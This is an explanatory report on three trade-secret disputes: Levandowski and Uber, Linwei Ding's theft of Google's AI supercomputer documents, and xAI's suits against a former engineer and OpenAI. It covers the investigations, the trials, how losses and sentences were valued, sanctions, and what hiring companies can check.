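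Stroz Friedberg's *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016) covers five employees and 53 devices and online accounts. Levandowski had said his personal laptop held no Google email, but it contained about 50,000 messages. About a month after leaving Google, he had also opened a Google document tracking the car project's progress. He told the investigators he had found five disks at home containing Google's source code and laser designs, and had mentioned them at a meeting with Uber in March 2016. By his account, one Uber executive told him to preserve the disks, while the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told him to "do what he needed to do". Levandowski said he then had them shredded. The shredding company's staff did not recognise him, but they had an illegibly signed receipt for five disks.

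Stroz thought many of Levandowski's other deletions might have been honest attempts to get rid of material he was not supposed to keep. But by March he knew an examination was coming and should have left the files for the examiners.

### How the evidence reached the court

Uber argued that the report was confidential because lawyers had commissioned it to prepare for litigation. Corley rejected this in June 2017. When Uber and Otto hired Stroz, they were on opposite sides of a possible sale, and Otto stood to gain if Uber found no reason to back out. By sharing the investigation with Otto, Uber had given up any protection the report might have had. In September, a federal appeals court refused Levandowski's request to block the report's release, as Justia's *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017) records. The report became public in early October. It showed that Uber had known about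 the Google files before the purchase but did not establish that Uber had possessed or used them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Key Filing Made in Fight Between Alphabet, Uber* (2017).

In late September, a few days before the report became public, Uber disclosed that it had found about 15,000 of Levandowski's emails and 85 gigabytes of his other documents. Alsup postponed the trial. He postponed it again after federal prosecutors told him about Richard Jacobs, a former Uber employee. Months earlier, Jacobs's lawyer had written to Uber alleging that it destroyed evidence and spied on competitors, and Uber had not disclosed the letter in the case. Alsup let Waymo use such evidence where it helped explain gaps in Waymo's proof, but refused to let the trial become about Uber's corporate culture. He also let Uber argue that it had relied on the Stroz investigation to keep Waymo's secrets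 out.

The trial began in February 2018, and the companies settled on the fifth day.

### What each sum measures

| Sum | Where it came from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About $680 million | Uber's agreed price for Otto, 2016 | A team, its work and its prospects |
| About $245 million in shares | Waymo's settlement with Uber, 2018 | What both sides would accept to end the trial |
| $179 million | Google's arbitration award against Levandowski, 2019 | His bonus, with interest and legal fees |
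| Up to $1.5 million | Plea agreement, 2020 | Estimated loss for sentencing |
| $756,499.22 | Restitution, 2020 | Waymo's costs of helping investigators |
| $95,000 | Criminal fine, 2020 | Punishment |

The $680 million was the price Uber promised for the whole of Otto, not just for Google's secrets, and nobody has worked out how much of it, if any, was for those secrets. Otto had about 30 employees in March 2016, 16 of them from Google, and Uber would have wanted their skills even if nobody had taken a file. The stock-based deal also "never paid out", according to *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (Rosenblatt, 2020).

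The settlement gave Waymo 0.34 percent of Uber. Axios' *Stunner* (2018) reports that the $245 million figure was based on a $72 billion valuation of Uber. IndustryWeek calculated that the same shares were worth $184 million at the $54 billion valuation from SoftBank's recent investment. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, originally wanted $1.86 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber and Waymo trade theft battle ends in surprise $245M settlement* (2018). Axios suggested that the smaller sum might reflect Waymo's failure to demonstrate economic harm at trial. Motorola could measure its losses and Hytera's profits from years of radio sales, but Uber had no comparable sales of self-driving cars. Alphabet also owned shares in Uber, so it had less reason to damage the company.

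Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, denied that any trade secrets had reached Uber. But the settlement also set up an independent review of Uber's software, and in 2019 the reviewer made final findings against some of its functions. Uber told investors it would probably have to pay for a licence or change the design, according to Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology*. The shares may not have been the full cost to Uber.

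The arbitration was a separate dispute about how Levandowski had left. Google had paid him a $120 million bonus and won it back. With interest and legal fees, the judgment came to $179,047,998.64, according to a filing by his bankruptcy lawyers, *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* (Keller and Silveira, 2022). Another of his lawyers told FreightWaves that the case "was not about trade secrets but about employees leaving". The amount therefore depended mostly on the bonus, not on the value of the files. Uber had promised to cover him but disputed the obligation, and he filed for bankruptcy. *Ex-Uber Engineer Approved to Shop Bankruptcy Plan for Votes* (Bloomberg Law, 2022) reports that under a 2022 settlement, Uber agreed to pay Google an undisclosed sum and Levandowski's estate agreed to pay up to $30 million.

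### One count, one document

Alsup had recommended a criminal investigation in 2017, during the civil case. A grand jury charged Levandowski in August 2019 with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. He agreed to plead guilty to one, and prosecutors dropped the rest. His plea covered the document tracking the project's progress, which Stroz had found on his laptop. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty* (2020) reports that he admitted downloading it to benefit himself and Uber. He also acknowledged storing the 14,000 archive files, but the plea did not require anyone to value them.

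The loss estimate of up to $1.5 million helped determine Levandowski's sentence. That amount is the upper limit of a loss bracket in the federal sentencing guidelines, so the two sides could agree on the bracket without calculating an exact loss. The restitution was smaller because it covered only Waymo's costs of assisting the investigation, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Google Engineer Levandowski to Plead Guilty to Theft*. The settlement with Uber was worth more than 300 times as much as the restitution, but the two sums compensated Waymo for different things. The $95,000 fine was a punishment and did not depend on the market value of self-driving technology.

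The plea agreement pointed to a prison term of 24 to 30 months, according to Gizmodo. Prosecutors asked for 27 months, and Levandowski asked for home confinement because of the pandemic. In August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months, calling the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, 2020). Alsup delayed the sentence because of the pandemic, and in 2021 President Trump pardoned Levandowski. The pardon spared him prison (Bloomberg News, 2022), but Google still had its civil judgment against him.

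### What a buyer or employer can check

An employer can start by asking candidates which devices and accounts they have used for work and whether any still hold a former employer's files. It should not ask what the files contain. The company may need to verify the answers, since Levandowski was mistaken about his own email. It should also tell recruits clearly to keep any files they find until lawyers can arrange their return. Deleting the files may look like a cover-up, and it destroys evidence that could have cleared the new employer.

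Forensic examiners can check more thoroughly. Stroz compared the serial numbers of the recruits' storage devices with connection records on their computers to see whether they had handed everything over. It also agreed to limit the Google information it passed to Uber's lawyers, and Uber's executives could not see the most sensitive documents. Without such limits, the check itself could give the buyer the secrets. But Stroz could not examine disks that no longer existed, and it could not tell which of some 176,000 source code files belonged to Google. Few companies would go to this much trouble for every new engineer, but it makes more sense for a company buying a competitor's former team for hundreds of millions of dollars.

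The buyer also has to be willing to act on the results. Once an investigation uncovers stolen files, the buyer knows about the theft, and any later use of the secrets is harder to defend. Uber committed itself in April, four months before it received the final report. It could have waited, insisted on the return of Google's files, or refused to cover the cost of deliberate theft.

Sameer Kshirsagar, another Waymo employee who joined Otto, had offer letters forbidding him to bring or use other companies' confidential information. Uber produced no such letter for Levandowski, and Alsup thought that a promise from him would have been "cold comfort" anyway.

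A company can also keep a recruit away from work that overlaps with the old job, and record who contributes to each design. Uber could find no document restricting Levandowski in this way. It took him off LiDAR only in 2017, the day before it filed one of its briefs opposing Waymo's request for an injunction. Doing so from the start would have helped Uber answer the claim that his knowledge had shaped Fuji, but Uber would have lost some of the expertise it had bought. After Uber fired him, Levandowski founded Pronto, which makes truck safety systems that do not use LiDAR.

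## Google and Linwei Ding: AI supercomputer designs and a Chinese start-up

Like Levandowski, Linwei Ding copied Google's files while planning a start-up, but no large company bought Ding's. Ding, a mid-level software engineer, worked on the data centres where Google trains its AI models. From 2022 he uploaded more than a thousand internal documents to a personal account while looking for a job, and later for investors, in China. In August 2026 the judge threw out his espionage convictions, leaving only those for theft. Nobody had shown that Ding built anything with the documents, so the court had to sentence him for a theft that had produced no sales or product and caused Google no obvious loss.

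### From work notes to a start-up

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI companies train their models, run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him access to internal documents about the data centres' hardware and software. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered his trial, describes him as a diligent note-taker. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website, Moma, into the Notes application on his work laptop.

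From 2021 a recruiter put Ding in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One company's technical staff worried that, because Google had built most of its infrastructure for itself, someone used to it might not adapt elsewhere. In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up then working on data security. On 21 May he converted 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer on 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 that prosecutors later called trade secrets.

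In August Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software group about Moma, but Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were subject to it "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". This is a fair summary of Californian law on general know-how, but Ding still worked for Google and was copying the documents.

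Ding spent the winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he and Yuan planned to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They met three large investment firms in April 2023, and none invested. One wanted a fuller explanation of how the system would work. Prosecutors said at trial that Ding uploaded more of Google's documents when investors asked for technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Those requests can't explain the first and largest batch, which he uploaded months before he met any investors.

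Ding left Rongshu in late April. The uploads stopped at about the same time, on 2 May according to the indictment and in April according to a later Justice Department account. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, for his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Zhisuan planned to develop a cluster management system, software that joins thousands of chips into one machine and divides the work among them. Prosecutors said that his demonstration video showed technology Google had built. They also said he had set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president he had never met, to write his own reference.

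After MiraclePlus accepted him, Ding agreed on 20 November 2023 to give one of its affiliates 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for investment. Four days later he presented Zhisuan at MiraclePlus's investor conference in Beijing. One slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. A Zhisuan document from the same week described Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding had hired two full-time employees and a part-time one. Google still employed him and did not know about either company.

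### Which of Google's safeguards failed and which worked

Google had guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor login and software that monitored files leaving its network. It trained its staff in confidentiality and made them sign agreements to protect its secrets and not to take on competing work. The indictment lists these precautions at length because prosecutors had to prove that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

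The monitoring software missed the uploads for almost a year. It checked for signs that a file was confidential, such as the author's Google identity or the internal folder it came from. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that copying and pasting text into notes had removed those signs. The system also tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day, so a batch of 129 files could easily go unnoticed.

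Ding set off an alarm at Google in early December 2023 by uploading another 66 files to a second personal account from China. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted all of Google's confidential information from his devices and accounts, and Fuller closed the case. A search of Google's logs would have shown the earlier uploads, as one did three weeks later.

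Google's location check should also have caught him. It compares where employees scan their badges with where they log in, and sends the security team an "Impossible Location Signal" if the two do not match. While Ding was in China that December, an intern scanned Ding's badge at the California office on three days. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch between those scans and his laptop's location. The intern testified that colleagues often scanned one another's badges after Google began requiring them to return to the office. Google also restricted network access for employees travelling to China, but this did not stop the December upload.

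Later that month, Ding downloaded the stolen documents from his personal account to his own computer. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. Two days later, Google's access controls blocked him from opening some internal documents.

Around 29 December, someone outside Google, whose identity is not publicly known, told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour and found the uploads in his logs. The next morning Ding came to the office on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. By then the logs had recorded what he had done, and copies of the files were still in his personal account. Google collected his laptop and phone on 4 January 2024 and contacted the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home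 on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". The warning signs were harder to spot among millions of daily events than they seem in hindsight, but by 8 December an investigator knew that Ding had made a suspicious upload. Checking Ding's earlier uploads would have taken far less work than monitoring everyone, and would have caught him before he downloaded the documents.

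### The seven categories of secret

Google trains its models on GPUs it buys and on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips it designs for AI. The stolen documents covered most of the system built around both kinds of chip. The indictment sorts them into seven categories. The first covers the inner workings of the TPU, including its main processor, its access to memory and its links to other TPUs. The second covers the design and performance of the chips, the machines that hold them and the larger systems that combine those machines. The third covers the software that manages a TPU's resources and assigns groups of TPUs to different jobs.

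The remaining categories covered Google's GPU systems, the software that organises thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom networking card called a SmartNIC. The card takes over communication tasks from a server's main processor and moves data quickly across a large network. Training a large model requires fast data transfer because the model does not fit on a single chip. Engineers split the work across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results and do no useful work while they wait for data.

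Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce even parts of the system from the documents. The two claims are partly compatible, because documents can spare engineers years of choosing between designs without telling them everything they need to build the system.

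How much a rival saved would also depend on who the rival was. Zhisuan intended to develop cluster software, so the documents on that subject would have been the most directly useful to it. To do much with a chip design, it would have needed chip engineers, a manufacturer and a great deal of money. A large Chinese technology company might already have all three. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* says that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips. The recruiter's feedback suggests that the savings might have been smaller, since Google had designed many of the parts to work with one another rather than with other companies' equipment.

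### How many documents?

Published accounts of the theft give very different numbers, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 14,000 pages | Everything Ding uploaded between May 2022 and spring 2023 |
| 1,255 documents | The same uploads, counted as documents |
| More than 1,000 unique files | The indictment's rounded figure for those uploads |
| 105 documents | The uploads that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
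| 2,425 pages | The pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 66 files | The separate upload that Google noticed in December 2023 |

The Justice Department's "more than two thousand pages" therefore refers to the alleged trade secrets, while the 14,000 pages in court reports include everything Ding uploaded in the first year. The alleged trade secrets were in 105 documents, which made up about 8 percent of the uploaded documents and 17 percent of the pages. Google considered the other 1,150 documents confidential too, but the government did not try to prove that they were trade secrets. Prosecutors sorted the 105 documents into the seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each, for a total of 14 counts.

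### The trial

A grand jury first charged Ding in March 2024, with four counts of theft. In February 2025 it added three more theft counts and seven espionage counts. Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, holding that the law required no contact with a foreign government, despite the word "espionage" in its title (Courthouse News). But at a hearing in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China (Law360's *USA v. Ding*).

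At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable care to protect them. More than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, some had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made some of the contents public. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said Google's staff did not seem to understand its system of confidentiality labels. The indictment, however, had alleged that Google limited access to employees whose jobs related to the subject.

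The defence also said Ding had copied personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors produced no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or even that he had opened the notes after uploading them. His lawyer, Lora Krsulich, compared him to many other Silicon Valley engineers who prepare to start a company while still working for someone else, and told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime.

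The prosecutor Casey Boome agreed that Ding was free to leave Google, start a business in China and want China to succeed, but not to take Google's technology and build the business on it. Prosecutors cited his lies to Google's investigator, the badge scans, the false reference and his promises to investors as evidence that he knew this. The theft charges required them to prove that he had taken the documents with the intent the statute describes, but not that he had used them.

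The jurors had to mark which documents they considered stolen trade secrets. On 29 January, after about three hours, they convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In June Chhabria rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reports. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he also denied Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial on 29 June, but had yet to decide whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government.

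### Why the espionage convictions fell

Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. His reasoning, which he had tested on both sides at hearings in May and June, depended on the order of events:

1. The intent to benefit a foreign government, or the knowledge that the theft will do so, must exist when the thief takes the secret.
2. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft consisted of the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023.
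3. Their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023.
4. Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, when that evidence already existed, but he had stolen them months earlier.
5. A reasonable jury could not conclude beyond reasonable doubt that he already had the necessary intent during the uploads.

Plenty of evidence from the autumn of 2023 connects Ding's plans to the Chinese state. Ding told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if MiraclePlus also took part. He met officials at a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing and listed a state-owned supercomputer maker as a prospective customer. In November he circulated slides that cited national AI policies. In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, saying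 he would help China reach an international standard in computing power. An internal memo from 14 December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

The prosecutors' first answer was that the later evidence showed an earlier plan. In May Boome said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could find that Ding had planned months ahead to do what he eventually did, and in June argued that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had thought of working with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. Juries may infer intent from later conduct, but Chhabria called this inference "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. In the spring of 2022 Ding was talking to a private start-up about a job, and Zhisuan did not yet exist.

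The prosecutors also argued that the December download was itself theft. One called the uploads and the download two instances of the same crime, because Ding had no permission to take the documents either time. Another described both as part of a single continuing scheme. Chhabria accepted that each upload could be a separate theft, since Ding took different information each time, but he did not see how moving stolen files could count as stealing them again.

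He also doubted that prosecutors could rely on this argument after the trial, because they had never asked the jury to treat the download as theft. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* quotes Fondo as saying prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences". They would have had to tell jurors that Ding stole the documents when he downloaded them, and that he already intended to benefit China. Chhabria might still have rejected the argument as a matter of law.

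Chhabria also questioned what the later evidence proved. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have ties to the government, and that nothing indicated Ding meant to give the government the secrets. At most, by late 2023 he intended "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). This part of the ruling is more open to dispute, because a state laboratory that buys a useful supercomputer benefits from it even if the seller cares only about the money. The problem of timing remains even if a court accepts that argument.

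### What was the theft worth?

With only the theft counts left, the length of Ding's sentence depended heavily on the dollar value of the loss. The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, recommend longer terms for larger losses. They generally use the harm the victim suffered or the harm the thief meant to cause, whichever is larger, so a court can treat a theft as serious even if investigators stop the thief before any damage occurs.

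The government relied on intended loss. At trial, it presented evidence that the documents represented a decade of work and millions of dollars, which suggested a large loss. But the cost of developing a secret is not necessarily what the thief meant the owner to lose. Google could still use its designs after Ding copied them. Zhisuan was looking for customers in China, and a sale there would not necessarily have taken a sale from Google. The jury had to find that Ding intended or knew that the theft would injure Google, but the statute does not require any particular amount of injury.

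MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not prove he had intended any. They cited Chhabria's findings that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. From this they calculated a recommended range of zero to six months, and they asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. In the August ruling, Chhabria had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

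On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. The prison term is roughly twice the maximum in the defence's range but well below the range that would normally apply to a loss in the millions. Levandowski's range was 24 to 30 months, under a plea agreement with an estimated loss of no more than $1.5 million and the usual credit for pleading guilty. Chhabria therefore seems to have given little weight to the cost of developing Google's system.

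The missing day may have been deliberate, because Ding held a green card. Under US immigration law, a sentence of a year or more for theft can make a non-citizen's deportation very likely.

The fine was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Even the higher figure is only a tenth of the standard $250,000 maximum for a single count. The restitution is also far less than the cost of designing an AI supercomputer. It may have covered the cost of responding to the theft, as Levandowski's did.

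MiraclePlus's standard offer of $300,000 for 7 percent of a start-up gives another indication of value, since it would put all of Zhisuan at about $4.3 million. That price would have covered the whole company, including Ding's skills, his business plan and his chances of finding customers. MiraclePlus also decided to invest after receiving an application that, according to prosecutors, misrepresented whose technology it was.

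Motorola's avoided-cost calculation against Hytera would have been hard to apply to Ding, who had made no comparable saving because he had not yet developed anything. A court could have valued the research he hoped to avoid, but only by assuming that Zhisuan could raise the money, hire the engineers and complete the project.

Other thieves have received much longer sentences than Ding for stealing secrets with military or intelligence uses. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on technology for detecting missiles, pleaded guilty to one count and got 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His restitution was $77,408, less than half of Ding's. Peter Williams, a manager at a defence contractor, sold eight components of hacking tools to a Russian broker and got 87 months.

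### Sanctions without an espionage conviction

On 19 October 2026, two months after the acquittal on the espionage counts, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. The three entities are two venture funds and a management partnership owned by one of the funds (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

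The sanctions came under the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to report regularly to Congress on foreign people and organisations that knowingly took part in or benefited from significant thefts of American trade secrets, and to impose sanctions on them. The theft must have contributed materially to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to cause one. Those who gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support can also face sanctions, as can the chief executives and board members of the organisations involved.

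The president must impose at least five of twelve penalties on a sanctioned organisation. They include freezing its property, cutting it off from US banking and foreign exchange, restricting its loans, barring it from government contracts and prohibiting Americans from investing in it. A sanctioned individual faces a property freeze and becomes ineligible for a US visa. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains these rules and reports that the government first used the Act in February 2026, against the Russian broker that had bought Williams's hacking tools.

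The Act doesn't require proof that a foreign government benefited, and the executive branch makes the finding without a jury. The State Department could therefore act against Ding's company, Zhisuan, even though the espionage case had failed. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department found that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft that took place on or after 5 January 2023. The finding therefore can't rest on the 2022 uploads, which included at least 55 of the 105 alleged secrets, but it could rest on the later uploads or the December download.

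The finding is somewhat hard to reconcile with the criminal case, in which Chhabria had concluded that Ding never built a product from the documents. It is therefore unclear how much Zhisuan gained from them. The company might have gained from Ding's claims about Google's technology, which helped him attract an investor.

The case against MiraclePlus is based on the seed money it gave Zhisuan for a stake. The State Department treated this investment as significant support for the theft. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out that the funding does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google. At trial, prosecutors had presented MiraclePlus as one of the organisations Ding deceived. It also signed the investment agreement more than six months after the last upload described to the jury as theft.

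The sanctions freeze any assets the five entities have under US jurisdiction, restrict their banking and foreign exchange transactions, and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. They probably matter more to MiraclePlus, which invests in every start-up it admits to its programme, than to Zhisuan, which had only a few employees in late 2023. They also give other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. The Treasury gave people until 19 January 2027 to wind up their dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities, but gave no such period for Zhisuan.

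China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified measures in response. It said the country's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment, not from stolen trade secrets.

Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports, and the Justice Department is appealing his acquittal on espionage. Because Chhabria acquitted Ding after the jury had found him guilty, the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. It would have to decide whether a reasonable jury could have inferred from Ding's dealings in late 2023 what he intended when he uploaded the documents.

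## xAI, its former engineers and OpenAI: when a hiring company is liable

Ding planned to use Google's files at his own company. When an engineer copies files before leaving for an established competitor, the owner of the secrets can sue both the engineer and the competitor. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models, did both. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, and in September it sued OpenAI, which had offered him a job. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, handled both cases. She acted against Li within days, but she dismissed the suit against OpenAI twice, the second time for good, because xAI had described its former employees' actions but almost none by OpenAI.

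### What xAI says Li copied

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he helped develop and train Grok and had access to components across all of the company's technology. xAI paid him partly in shares and helped him sell some of them in the summer of 2025. He received more than $4.7 million on 23 July and another $2.2 million on 25 July. xAI says it arranged the second sale to keep him at the company.

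The complaint alleges that on 25 July, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later. On 1 August, his last day at xAI, he signed a certificate saying he had returned all the company's documents. He was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August.

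xAI found the upload on 11 August, while reviewing logs from software that watches for data leaving the company. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, much faster than Google caught Ding, but ten days after Li had left. A check of the same logs before his last day would probably have caught it. xAI says the signed certificate persuaded it to let him go without investigating, much as Google had closed its inquiry after Ding signed a similar statement.

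Li met xAI on 14 and 15 August, accompanied by a criminal defence lawyer. xAI alleges that he admitted taking the files and concealing it, in conversation and in a handwritten statement. On 18 August he signed an agreement letting experts copy his devices and accounts. But xAI says he left out the password for the most important account and then said he could not remember it. According to xAI, he had changed that password a week earlier, after receiving its demand letter. xAI sued him on 28 August for breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, fraud and violation of California's computer-access law.

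If xAI describes the handwritten admission accurately, it would be strong evidence that Li copied files, but weaker evidence that they contained trade secrets, because that depends on what was in them and who else knew it. The complaint describes them only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features better than ChatGPT's. xAI's confidentiality agreement covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, which is broader than the legal definition of a trade secret. In its later suit against OpenAI, xAI alleged more specifically that Li had uploaded its entire source code.

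### A value in the billions

In its complaint, xAI estimates that a rival such as OpenAI could use what Li took to skip years of work and save "billions in R&D dollars", but it gives no calculation. xAI says it has invested billions in its intellectual property, including what Li took, and it seems to assume that a rival that obtains part of the results would save the whole investment. Motorola's damages expert, by contrast, had to estimate the staff-months behind each secret and leave out those that overlapped.

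OpenAI would also have saved less research than most companies by using the files. It released ChatGPT a year before the first version of Grok, and xAI said in its own complaint that OpenAI had more than 80 percent of the chatbot market. The files could have spared OpenAI only the research it had not already done, perhaps on methods where xAI was ahead. That might still be worth a great deal, but a court would need to compare the two companies' methods to find out. A company with plenty of computing power but no training code of its own would have gained much more from the same files.

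xAI also says in the complaint that money could not fully compensate it because the harm is difficult to quantify. This is a standard argument for an injunction, since courts grant one only when damages paid later would be inadequate, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim of billions. Lin did not have to value the secrets to restrain Li, and she dismissed the OpenAI case before either side had to prove what they were worth.

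### The restraining order and the criminal inquiry

On 2 September 2025 Judge Lin granted a temporary restraining order, which preserves the situation until a fuller hearing. To get it, xAI had to meet a much lower standard than it would at trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his personal devices and online accounts. He had to give them up for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to list everywhere he had stored or opened that information.

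The order barred Li from any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. Until then, he also could not communicate about generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers, who, read literally, included anyone who paid for ChatGPT. xAI had little reason to hurry its confirmation. The order was to expire on 7 October unless Lin or the parties extended it.

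xAI could not have kept Li out of OpenAI with a non-compete agreement, which California would refuse to enforce. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids injunctions that stop a person from taking a job. It allows conditions on the job, but only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation beyond what the person knows. The alleged copying gave Lin such evidence. She tied the restriction to files that Li could delete, not to knowledge he could not forget.

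Beck Reed Riden reports, from Li's court filings, that the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Agents took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, and the government told Li he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Li then invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. His lawyers argued that a list of his accounts would help prosecutors prove that he had the files and moved them.

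On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to attend a deposition but could refuse to answer individual questions. Because this is a civil case, the court may let a jury assume that the answers he withheld would have hurt him. Lin also allowed xAI to start seeking evidence from third parties.

*Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the suit against Li was continuing in February 2026 and that the FBI was still investigating him. It mentions no charges. The later dismissal of the OpenAI suit did not decide the claims against him. Lin had written that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees".

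### Eight departures

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025, according to OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025). It alleged that OpenAI had recruited eight of its engineers and executives to obtain secrets about Grok and xAI's data centres. It also claimed unfair competition under Californian law, but that claim depended on the alleged plan to obtain the secrets.

OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case, and in October xAI filed a longer complaint. Beck Reed Riden's summary lists the alleged secrets as Grok's source code and training methods, the design of xAI's computing clusters, business plans, and the cabling, power and cooling of its data centres. The firm also says Li opened his personal accounts from OpenAI's network and that OpenAI learned of this during his onboarding. This conflicts with Lin's ruling and the firm's own later account, in which Li never started at OpenAI.

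The allegations about the eight people differed greatly in seriousness. The details come from Belanger's article and Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

| Former employee | What xAI alleged | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Uploaded all of xAI's source code to a personal account and revealed secrets in a recruiting presentation | Any work at OpenAI, or any sign that OpenAI knew the presentation contained secrets |
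| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code and a recording of a staff meeting with Musk | Any use of them at OpenAI. Fraiture said he had deleted the material before he started |
| A finance executive | Knew data-centre secrets, took a lesser job at OpenAI and answered xAI's questions with abuse | Any use or disclosure of the secrets |
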